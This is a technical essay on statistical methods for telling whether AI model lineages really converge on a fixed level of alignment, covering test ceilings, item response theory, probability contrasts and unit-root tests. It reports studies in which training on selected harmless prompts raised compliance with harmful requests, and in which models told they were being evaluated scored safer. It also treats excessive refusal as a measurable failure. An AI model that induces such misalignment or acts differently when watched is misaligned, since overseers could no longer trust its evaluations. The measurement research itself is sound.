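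The thresholds act like prompts of different difficulty, so the average rating has the same problem as a mixed test. Suppose a judge on a scale of 1 to 5 gives a 4 readily but reserves the 5 for exceptional answers, with α = 1 and thresholds at −3, −2, −1 and 3. As the trait rises from −2 to 5 in equal steps, the logit of the rescaled average rises by 0.63 in the first step, by 0.37 when the average rating is about 4, and by 0.86 in the last step. The lineage would seem to pause at "good" because of how the judge uses the scale.

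Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed three leading journals and found that every article that analysed agree-or-disagree ratings treated them as ordinary numbers. They show that this can produce false effects, hide real ones and even reverse the order of two groups. A reversal can happen when one model is better on average but more variable, because its worst answers lower its rating while its best answers can't score above the maximum. Averaging several ratings doesn't fix these errors. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that collecting more data doesn't either, because the error is in the statistical model.

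An ordered model can also allow for differences between judges, which matters when a developer changes the judge with each generation. *AGORA* (2026) gives every judge its own sharpness and thresholds, which takes ten numbers per judge for a ten-point scale. This works only if several judges rate some of the same answers, since otherwise a stricter judge can't be distinguished from a worse model. Patel and colleagues had five judges mark the same answers to their reasoning problems. The judges differed in leniency by up to 8.2 points, but after correction, the ability estimates from any one judge were within about 0.13 log-odds of the joint estimates on average.

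### A rule for a table of scores

1. If the scores are averages of ratings, ask for the individual ratings and fit an ordered model. Without them, a logit of the average can't settle whether there is a pull.
2. If the scores are pass rates, work out how many prompts each model failed. Where the answer is none, record a lower limit for the trait instead of a value. With only one or two failures, check whether the result changes with the size of the correction.
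3. Read the failures of the best models to see how many are errors in the labels or the judging. If a score is within about two standard errors of a plausible ceiling, treat it as inconclusive. Anthropic took a similar view of some capability tests for Claude Mythos 5.1. Its automated tests of AI research skills had saturated, so it did not run them and relied mainly on other evidence.
4. If there are separate results for easy and hard prompts, transform each group before averaging.
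5. Repeat the regression with the logit and the probit, and with the highest and lowest plausible ceilings. If the pull appears under only some of these choices, the table cannot show whether it is real.

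## Measures without a built-in ceiling

When scores can't show whether alignment is really returning to a fixed point, researchers need measures with a higher ceiling. A long-standing solution from psychology is to write harder questions and put the old and new tests on a single scale. Other measures replace pass rates with probabilities, internal activations, counts of rare failures or direct comparisons between models. None of these has a fixed maximum, but each has a practical limit.

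### Linking easy and hard tests

Item response theory estimates the trait of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question, or item, from the same record of passes and failures. Its two-parameter form gives each item its own difficulty b and steepness a:

probability of passing = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that make the observed results most probable. Because the estimates account for item difficulty, a system that passes 70% of hard items can rank above one that passes 90% of easy items, as *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) points out.

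Tests can be linked if some models take both. Suppose an old safety test has a difficulty of 0, a new one has an unknown difficulty, and both have a steepness of 1.

| | Old test | New test | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | – | A's trait is 0 |
| Model B | 95% | 27% | B's trait is 3, so the new test's difficulty is 4 |
| Model C | – | 88% | C's trait is 4 + 2 = 6 |

Model C would have scored 99.8% on the old test, where its lead over later models would have been almost invisible.

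The largest example of linking for AI, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, concerns capabilities. It linked 179 models and 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. It left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because linking depends on the same models taking several benchmarks. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, since predictions stay the same if you add a constant to every trait and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. The paper fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year without levelling off, while individual benchmarks saturated.

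The top of the scale is its least certain part. According to the paper, its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high because few models do well on them. Changes of pace are also hard to detect. When the researchers simulated data with no acceleration, their method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

### Errors in the links

Any error in the link affects every model measured only on the new test. With 500 prompts per test, sampling noise in model B's two scores gives the new test's difficulty a typical error of 0.23. If each later test is linked only to the one before it, the errors add up like the steps of a random walk, to about 0.46 after four links and 0.92 after sixteen. These errors can make a lineage with a real fixed point seem to wander, the opposite of the false reversion that ordinary sampling noise produces in a random walk. Testing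 old models on new items reduces the problem, if the old models are still available.

Analysts can also link tests through shared items. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a paper on items that work differently for different groups, warns that a badly chosen shared item can hide such differences in some items and create false ones in others. In AI, the most likely cause of a bad shared item is training on the test. Suppose a model has a trait of 3, and training has made shared items of difficulty 2 as easy for it as items of difficulty 1. It scores 88% on them instead of 73%, so the analyst puts its trait at 4. This leads the analyst to overestimate the difficulty of the new items by one unit, and every later model tested on those items appears one unit better than it is.

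The supply of harder items may also run out. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that only scarce experts can write items that separate the best models, and that the cost of writing them rises ever faster as models improve. They assume this acceleration in their economic model, and their argument is mainly about capabilities. Safety items pose a further problem, because making a request more ambiguous can make it harder, but a model that refuses it may then be overcautious.

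### A model that passes everything

Item response theory does not remove the problem of perfect scores. The slope of the log-likelihood, which shows whether a higher trait would fit the results better, is the sum over all items of

a × (x − P)

where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and P is the predicted probability of passing. If the model passes every item, every term is a(1 − P), which is positive at any finite trait. A higher trait always fits better, so there is no finite best estimate.

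*Rasch Analysis of the Mathematics Self Concept Questionnaire* (2018) removes people with perfect scores, because its formula would otherwise divide by zero. In a lineage, this would remove exactly the generations whose progress is in question. Most AI studies instead add a prior, an assumption about which traits are likely before any results come in. The usual one is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which subtracts θ from the slope. For a model that passes n items with a steepness of 1, the estimate is then the point where

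θ = expected number of failures

With 500 items of difficulty 0, this happens at 4.7. A model at 4.7 would be expected to fail between four and five of those prompts, although the real model failed none. The value rises to 6.6 with 5,000 items, and to 5.8 with 500 items and a prior twice as wide. If a lineage kept improving after it passed every item, its estimate would level off at one of these values, depending partly on the analyst's choice of prior.

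### Item response theory in safety tests

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks. One benchmark consisted of 1,000 prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data. On it, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated traits ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with scores of 95.7% and 99.9% could be nearly five units apart on the trait scale.

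Much of this spread comes from stretching the scale. The log-odds of those two scores already differ by 3.8, and the estimated traits put models in almost the same order as the raw scores. A score of 99.9% means one failure in 1,000 prompts, so the highest estimates depend heavily on chance and on the prior. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that the difficulties are specific to the group of models tested. If an analyst refitted the scale to each year's models and set their average to zero, a lineage that improved at the average rate would appear not to improve.

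Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, examined 192 models on eight benchmarks and found that the results did not fit a single safety trait. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77). A lineage could therefore rise without limit on the strictness scale by refusing more of everything.

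The estimates also depend on test conditions. When the researchers told models in system prompts that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, the estimated trait on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69 and a maximum of 3.94. With σ = 0.5, the median shift is larger than three typical generations of change, although the models' weights had not changed.

Caution is a trait that a model can have too much of. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each item a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and make the probability of success proportional to

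1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b₁))) × 1/(1 + e^(−a(b₂ − θ)))

The steepness and height are adjusted so that success is certain in the middle of the band and about 50% likely at each edge. For a band from 0 to 4 and an initial steepness of 2, a trait that rises steadily from −1 to 5 gives scores of 7, 50, 94, 100, 94, 50 and 7%. The lineage would seem to reach a good state, stay there and then collapse, even though its trait rose by one unit every generation. Items with different bands can reveal the steady rise.

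Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) provide 8,376 such items for 28 tendencies, including need for power and Machiavellianism, in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, but have not yet used them to measure an AI system. Their scale runs from −3 to +3, and no item separates a model at +3 from one further out, so this bank has a practical ceiling and floor as well. A second language model, which rated the items without seeing their intended bands, matched the intended band exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

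### Probabilities of chosen answers

A model assigns a probability to every answer, including answers it almost never gives. An analyst with access to these probabilities can write one safe and one unsafe answer to a prompt, then subtract the safe answer's log-probability from the unsafe answer's. If the model could give only those two answers, the difference would be exactly the log-odds of an unsafe answer, with no sampling noise. The difference has no limit, because a probability can keep halving without ever reaching zero.

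This contrast can change long before observed behaviour does. If the probability of an unsafe answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the contrast rises by about 6.9. A test that samples one answer to each of 100 prompts would most likely find no unsafe answers before or after the increase.

Longer answers have lower probabilities, since the model has to choose more tokens (words or parts of words). Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore divide by length:

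contrast = log P(unsafe)/length of unsafe answer − log P(safe)/length of safe answer

They averaged the contrast between unsafe answers from a model that had become misaligned and safe answers from the original over a set of harmful prompts. They used this contrast to select training data rather than to track a lineage, choosing from a bank of harmless prompts those on which self-distillation should raise it most. Training on the chosen prompts raised compliance with harmful requests from 31% to as much as 83% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 70% for Phi-4 14B. In earlier trials, randomly generated harmless prompts had not caused misalignment. This is fairly good evidence that the contrast is related to behaviour, though it doesn't show how much behaviour changes when the contrast changes by a given amount.

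Dividing an answer's log-probability by its length can hide the most important part of a change. In the same experiments, the models' probabilities changed mostly in the first few tokens. If training makes each of the first three tokens of a 100-token answer ten times as likely and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole answer becomes a thousand times as likely, but its average log-probability per token rises by only 0.07.

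The contrast's main weakness is that it depends on the chosen answers. A successor might be willing to help with the same request but word its answer differently, or its new style might make both old answers less likely by different amounts. Using many pairs of answers reduces this problem. If a model reasons at length before it answers, the probabilities also depend on that reasoning, so the analyst has to average over many samples, which brings back some noise. Developers of closed models often don't publish the probabilities. The contrast is therefore most useful for comparing closely related models, such as successive stages of one training run, on a few well-understood kinds of request.

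### Distance along a trait direction

When a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A trait direction is a direction in the space of activations that separates more of a trait from less of it. Chen and colleagues (2025) compute directions called persona vectors by prompting a model to give answers that show a trait and answers that don't, then subtracting the average activations of the second group from those of the first. Vo and colleagues instead built their owl direction by comparing owl-trained models with the original model on the same prompts.

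Let v be the direction, scaled to length 1. The reading for a model is

v · (activations of the model − activations of the original model)

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. This gives the distance that the model has moved along v, and nothing in the formula limits it. The cosine, a common alternative, measures only the angle between the movement and the direction. Suppose a model has moved 6 units along the trait direction and 8 at right angles to it, and its successor has moved only 3 and 4. The distance has halved, but the cosine is 0.6 both times. The cosine also cannot exceed 1, so it would bring back a ceiling.

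In practice, a model's activations can grow only so much before it stops working normally, which limits how far a trait can grow. At the layer where Vo and colleagues found steering most effective, a push of 300 units was already 93% as large as the model's typical activation. The method also requires a direction in the activations to mean the same thing in every generation. Vo and colleagues' models all started as copies of one base model, but if developers train each generation from scratch, the same direction may mean something else in the next model, or nothing.

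Researchers must also know which trait to look for. A direction for flattery won't detect a tendency to hide mistakes unless the two overlap. Researchers have no agreed set of examples for building a direction for alignment as a whole, so a projection can track a particular fault but not a lineage's general alignment.

There is little evidence that equal distances mean equal changes in disposition. In the owl lineages, the share of owl answers fell much faster than the probe reading, and without the default system prompt the share reached zero while the reading was still positive. A larger distance seems to go with more of the trait, but there are too few results to define a unit. The reading also depends on the layer, and nobody knows at which layer, if any, equal distances match equal changes in disposition.

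### Rates of rare failure

The negative logarithm of a model's failure rate can rise without limit as failures become rarer. If researchers estimate it directly, by collecting many answers and counting m failures, the logarithm has an error of about 1/√m, whatever the rate. Showing that the failure rate has halved takes roughly 24 failures from the earlier model and 12 from the later one. If the earlier model fails once in 100,000 answers, researchers need 2.4 million answers from each model.

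False alarms also limit how low a failure rate can be measured. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 and the true failure rate is one in a million, a million answers will produce about one real failure and 100 false alarms. Unless people check the flagged answers, the measured rate won't fall below one in 10,000.

The tail method needs fewer answers. Researchers estimate the probability of a bad answer for each prompt, then measure how the highest probability grows as they add prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 10 prompts has a one-in-a-billion chance of a bad answer, the riskiest of 100 has one in ten million and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 100,000. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a chance of one in 1,000, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have one in ten. Jones and colleagues based their 2025 forecasts of rare behaviour on this kind of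 extrapolation. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because no probability exceeds 1, so the forecast depends on an assumption about the shape of the tail. It also assumes that real users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

Researchers can also count how many attempts it takes to make a model misbehave. If each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, the average count is 1/p, so its logarithm is the log failure rate with the sign reversed. A single count is very noisy. When the average is 1,000, one count in ten will fall below 51 or above 3,000. The logarithm of a single count has a typical error of 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 successive changes would have a correlation of −0.46, almost as strong as in pure noise. Averaging 100 counts per model weakens the correlation to −0.04. If researchers give up after a fixed number of attempts, they know only that the count is above that number,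 and the measure has a ceiling again.

A failure rate is the most direct measure of the harm users will encounter, but it measures the model's disposition less directly. If a handful of strange prompts cause most failures, developers can greatly reduce the rate by fixing the model's responses to those prompts, without changing how it behaves on others.

### Which of two models behaves better?

Instead of scoring models separately, a judge can compare two models' answers and choose the better-behaved one. The standard model for such choices, called Bradley–Terry, gives each model a strength s:

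probability that A beats B = 1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

If model A beats model B 73% of the time, A is one unit stronger. A chain of models that each beat their predecessor 73% of the time gains one unit per generation indefinitely. Elo ratings in chess and on AI leaderboards work similarly.

When both models behave well and the judge sees no difference, a common solution is to count the tie as half a win for each. Suppose models A and B are tested on the same prompts and the judge prefers the safe answer whenever only one is safe. A's share of wins is then ½ plus half the amount by which B's failure rate exceeds A's. For small differences, the gap in strength is about twice the difference in failure rates, so it is still roughly a difference between bounded scores.

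The table returns to the lineage that improves by ln 2 per generation, whose failure rate falls from 50% to 3% in five generations.

| Generations compared | 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons without a tie | 50% | 40% | 27% | 16% | 9% |
| Strength gained, ties count as half | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Strength gained, ties left out | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

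If ties count as half-wins, the strengths converge on a value about one unit above the start. Leaving out the ties gives the true improvement every time, because the newer model wins two thirds of the comparisons that have a winner. This works even if the prompts differ in difficulty, provided their curves are equally steep, so it avoids the error of averaging easy and hard prompts before taking the logit. It needs only pass-or-fail results for each prompt, which many developers already have.

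As models fail less often, fewer comparisons between them are useful. When two models have failure rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, only about three comparisons in a thousand have a winner. If one model wins all of them, the gap between the models has no finite estimate. Forcing the judge to pick a winner every time doesn't help. It will either guess, which has the same effect as splitting ties, or choose by length and style, which aren't measures of alignment.

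Comparing distant generations also reveals little about the size of the gap between them, because the newer one nearly always wins. Analysts can compare neighbouring generations and add up the gaps, but the errors accumulate, as in a chain of linked tests. Strengths are also only relative, so if a leaderboard keeps the average rating of its current models fixed, a lineage that improves as fast as its rivals will keep the same rating and seem to have reached a fixed point. Keeping old models on the leaderboard with fixed ratings prevents this.

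### No upper limit, but no guarantee of equal units

A measure without a maximum can still make a trait appear to return to a fixed point if equal changes in the trait produce unequal changes in the reading. Suppose a probe's reading is the square root of a trait's distance from the original model, positive in one direction and negative in the other. The reading has no upper or lower limit. At a distance of 4, it is 2. A step of one unit outward raises it to 2.24 and a step inward lowers it to 1.73, so the average after one step of a random walk is 1.98. Readings on both sides would tend to drift toward zero, and an analyst might conclude that the original model was a fixed point.

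Two scales can predict scores about equally well and still lead to different conclusions about whether progress is slowing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* repeated its analysis with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100% in place of the logistic curve, and the two explained 86.8% and 86.4% of the variation in scores. On the logistic curve, a rise from 90% to 99% takes 6.6 times as much improvement as a rise from 40% to 49%, while on the straight line both take the same amount.

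Estimating the contraction rate requires a measure with equal units, at least over the range the lineage covers. Many other questions require only a measure that ranks models correctly and still gives different models different scores.

| Question | Suitable measure | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Is a lineage still improving after it has saturated a test? | Linked item bank | Enough models have taken both old and new items, and the best model still fails some |
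| Is a training run changing a model before its behaviour changes? | Log-probability contrast | The result holds for many pairs of answers |
| Does a known trait survive in descendants of one base model? | Activation projection | The direction predicts behaviour in each generation |
| How often will a deployed model cause harm? | Rare-failure rate | The test prompts resemble real use, and people have checked the flagged failures |
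| Is a model better behaved than its predecessor? | Pairwise comparison without ties | Enough comparisons have a winner |

An analyst estimating k should use at least two measures whose units are derived differently, such as a linked item bank and a log-probability contrast. If one shows half of each deviation disappearing per generation and the other shows a steady trend, the units could explain the disagreement, and neither estimate is safe to report alone.

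## Telling a real basin from an artefact of the scale

When two measures disagree about whether a lineage is returning to a fixed point, an analyst has to decide which of them has equal units. The basin hypothesis is about the trait θ, but nobody observes θ directly, and any strictly increasing function of θ puts the models in the same order. For many processes, one of those functions removes the pull toward the fixed point.

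### A scale without the pull

Suppose a trait moves continuously, without jumps. At level x its expected change is b(x) per generation, and random movement typically adds or subtracts σ. If an analyst replaces x by an increasing function S(x), the second-order expansion gives

expected change in S = b·S′ + ½σ²·S″

This is zero at every level if S″/S′ = −2b/σ². The solution appears in the lecture notes *One-dimensional homogeneous diffusions* under the name "scale function", and its slope is

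S′(x) = exp(−∫ 2b/σ² dx)

In a basin with its fixed point at 0, b = −kx, so the slope is e^(kx²/σ²). *The Invariant Distribution of a Diffusion* gives the same function when k and σ are both 1. The table uses σ = 0.5 and k = 0.1, so the trait keeps about 90% of each deviation per generation.

| Trait x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(x) | 0 | 1.15 | 3.85 | 18.7 |
| Size of random steps in S, compared with those at 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 5 | 37 |

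At x = 2, the pull lowers S at a rate of 0.2 × 4.95 = 0.99 per generation. The curvature of S raises it at a rate of ½ × 0.25 × 7.92 = 0.99, so the two cancel. They also cancel at all other levels.

On a scale with finite limits, zero expected change at each instant adds up to zero over a longer period. Other scales need a further condition, which is the subject of *A remark on conditions that a diffusion in the natural scale is a martingale* (2017). (A martingale is a process whose expected future value equals its present value.) The basin meets this condition, so the average of S over all the levels that the trait might reach one generation later is exactly the starting value of S. Someone who recorded S once per generation would therefore find no average movement towards the fixed point, even though the fixed point is real.

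When trait levels are measured in S, the pull appears as uneven spacing between them. According to the lecture notes, the probability that a trait reaches a high level before a low one is its distance from the low level divided by the distance between the two levels, both measured in S. From x = 1, the trait has a 1.15/18.7 = 6% chance of reaching 3 before it returns to 0, compared with a one in three chance for a random walk. These probabilities are the same on every scale, but they look like a pull only on some scales.

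Movement towards a point is therefore not evidence of a basin until the analyst has justified the choice of scale. One defensible rule is to choose the scale on which random steps are the same size at every level, as they are in a random walk with constant σ. S breaks this rule badly, because its steps are 37 times as large at x = 3 as at x = 0. For a random walk converted to a score y by a logistic curve, the rule leads back to log-odds, because steps in the score shrink in proportion to y(1 − y).

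An analyst can check the rule by comparing lineages at different levels. If models near a trait value of 0 and models near 3 vary equally in log-odds from one generation to the next, after allowing for sampling noise, then log-odds are a reasonable scale for estimating k. The rule is still a convention, and it would not fit a process whose random steps really are larger at some levels.

### What no rescaling can change

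Strictly increasing functions preserve the order of values. If generation 7 is better aligned than generation 4 on one scale, it is also better aligned on any scale related to the first by such a function, and new records occur at the same generations on both.

They also preserve whether the process settles into a fixed long-run distribution of levels. The lecture notes prove that such a distribution exists only if the total area under 2/(σ²S′) is finite. For the basin in the table, the area is finite, and the trait settles into a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.1. For a random walk, S′ is constant, so the area is infinite and no such distribution exists. Expressing the basin in S stretches its distribution so much that the long-run average no longer exists, but the distribution still does.

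A random walk scored through a logistic curve fails this test. Its average score moves towards 50%, but its scores never settle into a fixed distribution between 0 and 100%.

The scale also doesn't affect whether the influence of a process's starting point fades. Econometricians usually ask whether a series has a unit root, but a curved transformation can blur the distinction between series that have one and series that don't. For example, Corradi shows that a strictly convex polynomial of a random walk keeps a unit-root component, but its changes may also have long memory. Corradi therefore classifies series by whether they have long memory, which a random walk keeps under any strictly increasing transformation.

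In a basin, by contrast, if two copies start at different levels and then receive the same random shocks, the gap between them shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt), where t is the number of generations. With k = 0.1, 37% of the gap remains after ten generations and 5% after thirty. On another scale, the percentages would differ, but the gap would still close.

These properties do not distinguish every basin from every effect of a limit. A trait confined between two hard limits also settles into a stable distribution that doesn't depend on where it started, even if nothing pulls on it between them. For that case an analyst needs the tests for known limits that Cavaliere and others developed. A ceiling that clips the score is a different problem, because the score no longer strictly increases with the trait.

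### Tests that use only the order of the scores

The rank test that Granger and Hallman proposed uses only the ranks of the values, so it gives the same answer for raw scores, log-odds and S. *Rank Based Dickey–Fuller Test Statistics* (Fotopoulos and Ahn, 2003) describes it as a Dickey–Fuller test with ranks in place of the observations. The following example applies it to a lineage that scores 62, 80, 71, 90, 97 and 94%.

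1. Replace each score by its rank, counting from the lowest. The ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4, 6 and 5.
2. Regress each change in rank on the rank before it. The changes are +2, −1, +2, +2 and −1, and the estimated k is 0.53.
3. Divide the slope by its standard error, which gives a t statistic of −1.4.
4. Do the same for many simulated random walks of six values, and see how often they give a statistic at least as negative.

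The regression gives a k of 0.60 on the raw scores, 0.46 on the log-odds, and 0.53 on the ranks of either. The rank-based k is not an unbiased estimate of anything, because ranks can't go below 1 or above the length of the series. The ranks of the simulated walks have the same limits, so the comparison in the last step is fair.

Other tests with "rank" in their names don't have this advantage. The tests in Breitung and Gouriéroux (1997), *Rank tests for unit roots*, and Zhou, van den Akker and Werker (2018), *Semiparametrically Point-Optimal Hybrid Rank Tests for Unit Roots*, rank the steps rather than the levels. Ranking the steps protects a test against unusual distributions of random shocks. Breitung and Gouriéroux's test is exact for a random walk with a trend, provided the shocks are independent and follow the same distribution. But a change of scale can reorder the steps, so an analyst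 who uses these tests still has to defend a scale. For example, a rise in the trait from 0 to 1 is smaller than a rise from 3 to 4.5, but on a logistic test the first adds 23 points and the second adds less than 4.

Aparicio, Escribano and García (2004), in *A Range Unit Root Test*, count records instead. A record is a value above the series' previous maximum or below its previous minimum. The test statistic is the number of records divided by the square root of the series' length. As Kunst (2009) explains in *A Nonparametric Test for Seasonal Unit Roots*, the count grows like √n for a random walk of n values, but only like log n for a series that keeps returning to the same level. A low count is therefore evidence of reversion.

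Aparicio and colleagues simulated random walks of 100 values, transformed them and applied both tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Transformation of the random walk | False alarms, Dickey–Fuller | False alarms, record count |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | 46% | 4% |
| Exponential | 92% | 3% |
| Logarithm of the value plus 100 | 28% | 4% |
| Sine | 100% | 88% |

The record count fails for the sine because that function isn't increasing. The 28% is suspicious because a walk of 100 steps typically ends about 10 units from its start, and over that range the logarithm of the value plus 100 is almost a straight line. Something other than curvature probably raised the Dickey–Fuller figures, so the table overstates the advantage, but the difference for the exponential is too large for that to explain.

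### Ties, trends and ten generations

Neither test works when a lineage has perfect scores. Once it has scored 100%, no later generation can set a new maximum, however much its trait improves, so the record count stops rising, as it would in a basin. The rank test has to give all the perfect scores the same rank, so it also indicates that the lineage has stopped changing. Breaking the ties at random only adds noise. Critical values from simulated random walks without a ceiling don't apply, because those walks have almost no ties.

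Ranks alone also cannot distinguish a steady trend from a smooth approach to a fixed point. A lineage whose failure rate halves each generation has the ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and so does a lineage settling into a basin from below. In both cases every change in rank is +1, so k is zero.

A short series isn't enough to tell even a random walk from a basin. In ten generations, a random walk with symmetrical steps sets an average of 5.0 new records after its first value. Suppose instead that a lineage's traits are drawn independently from the same distribution in each generation, which is the strongest pull a basin can have without overshooting. That lineage still sets 3.9 records on average, and it sets four or more 60% of the time. Only 14% of such lineages would set two or fewer. After a hundred generations, the averages are much easier to tell apart, at 20.5 for the random walk and 8.4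 for the independent draws.

Aparicio and colleagues publish critical values only for series of 100 observations or more. In simulated series of 100 observations with a retention of 0.5, their test detected the pull 80% of the time and the Dickey–Fuller test detected it 100% of the time. With a retention of 0.95, their test detected it 40% of the time and the Dickey–Fuller test 18%. Kunst adds that the theory assumes independent steps, so an analyst must first remove any correlation between successive changes. Some tests that rank the steps, including those in *A class of simple distribution-free rank-based unit root tests*, have exact false-alarm rates in short series, but how well they detect a pull depends heavily on the starting value.

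Better statistics can't overcome the shortage of data. Zhou and colleagues restate the standard result that the smallest detectable k shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of observations. If detection depends mainly on k multiplied by T, finding a k of 0.5 in ten generations is about as hard as finding a k of 0.05 in a hundred, where the Dickey–Fuller test succeeded 18% of the time. The approximation is crude for such short series, but a single lineage of ten models clearly isn't enough to tell a real basin from an artefact of the scale.

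### A model of the hidden trait

Rank tests discard the size of every change, the number of prompts and the difficulty of each one. An analyst who has this information can use it in a model with two equations. One is the equation for a basin, applied to the trait instead of the score:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + c − k·θₜ + σ·zₜ

Here z is a random draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the fixed point is c/k. If k is zero, c is the trend.

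The other is the two-parameter curve from item response theory, which turns the trait into results:

probability that generation t passes item i = 1/(1 + e^(−aᵢ(θₜ − bᵢ)))

The steepness aᵢ and difficulty bᵢ should come from other models, so that the lineage's own movement doesn't distort them. If the judge makes mistakes, the analyst adds the floor and ceiling those mistakes create. The data are the actual passes and failures, so a perfect score enters as 500 passes out of 500. That result is compatible with any sufficiently high trait, so the analyst doesn't need to correct for infinite log-odds.

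A computer then considers many possible histories of the trait and weights each by how probable it makes the recorded results. This gives the best estimates of c, k and σ, but the estimate of k will still be biased because the lineage is short. Simulating the random walk through the actual test accounts for this bias and for those caused by the scale and the noise.

1. Fit the model with k fixed at zero, leaving c free so that a trend can explain the scores.
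2. Use that fit to simulate thousands of lineages with the same number of generations as the real one.
3. Give each simulated lineage the same items, with the same number of answers, judge errors and rounding. If the developer changed the test halfway through, change it at the same point.
4. Estimate k for every simulated lineage exactly as for the real one.
5. Count how many simulated estimates are at least as large as the real one. If more than 5% are, the real estimate is no evidence of a pull.

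The estimator in the fourth step can be as simple as a regression of score changes on scores, because whatever exaggerates the pull in the real lineage also exaggerates it in the simulated ones. A better estimator, though, makes a real pull easier to detect.

In the coin-toss lineage of five generations, with no limit on the scale, ten of the 16 possible paths give a k of 1 or more, so a random walk appears to recover completely within one generation 62.5% of the time. The largest possible estimate, 2, comes from two of the 16 paths, or 12.5%, so no result from five such generations could pass a 5% test.

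The simulated lineages depend on values that the analyst knows only roughly, so it is safest to repeat the procedure over the plausible ranges and keep the highest probability. The starting trait is often the most important of these values, and if the first model passed every item, only harder items can narrow it down. The analyst should also vary σ and replace the logistic curve with a normal one.

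Econometricians have a related tool, the dynamic Tobit model, for series that spend time at a hard limit. Bykhovskaya and Duffy used it to measure how often an ordinary test wrongly rejects a random walk that starts on a floor it can't cross. The test did so 20% of the time, although its nominal false-alarm rate was 5%.

Bykhovskaya and Duffy (2025), in *Estimation of a Dynamic Tobit Model with a Unit Root*, show how to estimate such a model without knowing in advance whether the series wanders or reverts. If it reverts, ordinary least squares gives the wrong answer even when the series is long. Their maximum-likelihood method uses the probability density of the exact value for each observation above the floor, and the probability that the series would have landed at the floor or lower for each observation on it. They prove that estimates from this method and from an alternative based on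 absolute errors converge on the true values for persistent series, as earlier work had shown for reverting ones.

A series with no pull toward a fixed point still settles into a stable pattern if a constant trend keeps pushing it against the floor of the scale. If repairs steadily lower a failure tendency that cannot go below zero, and random faults keep raising it, the tendency will hover near zero. This would look like a basin, but it would last only as long as the repairs continued.

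These Tobit models describe confined series. Most alignment scores are probably clipped instead, and for those the two equations above are more suitable.

### Changing the difficulty of the test

A check that takes less work is to score the same generations on two tests, one with easier items and one with harder items. If the scoring curve created the fixed point, it will lie at the same score on both tests. A real fixed point will lie at the same trait level, so its score will be lower on the harder test.

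The table shows the expected change in the next generation's score, in percentage points, for lineages at three trait levels. The easier test has a difficulty of 0 and the harder one has a difficulty of 4. The basin has a retention of 0.8 and a fixed point at a trait level of 2, and σ is 0.5 throughout.

| Trait now | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, easier test | −1.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
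| Random walk, harder test | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| Basin, easier test | +2.6 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Basin, harder test | +1.5 | +1.0 | −2.6 |

For the random walk, every lineage seems to fall on the easier test and rise on the harder one, because the false fixed points are at traits of 0 and 4 respectively. For the basin, low lineages rise and high lineages fall on both tests. The apparent fixed point is at a score of about 83% on the easier test and 17% on the harder one, which correspond to traits of 1.6 and 2.4.

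The basin's two values differ because the scoring curve still shifts each one slightly towards its test's difficulty. Changing the difficulty by 4 moves an artefact's apparent fixed point by 4, but this basin's by only 0.8. Once the scores are converted to log-odds, the basin's fixed point should be at 2 on both tests, apart from noise.

The check is also useful for steady improvement, which rank tests cannot detect. The next table again shows the lineage that improves by ln 2 per generation and the one that approaches a fixed point at a trait of 5 with a retention of 0.8. Both start at a trait of 0, and the harder test here has a difficulty of 6.

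| Generation | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend, easier test | 97.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Basin, easier test | 96.6% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| Trend, harder test | 7% | 72% | 99% |
| Basin, harder test | 7% | 18% | 24% |

On the easier test, both lineages level off near the top. On the harder one, the lineage with the trend rises 65 points between generations 5 and 10, while the other slows down at a low score. A developer that has kept the old models can run this check in a few days without training anything new.

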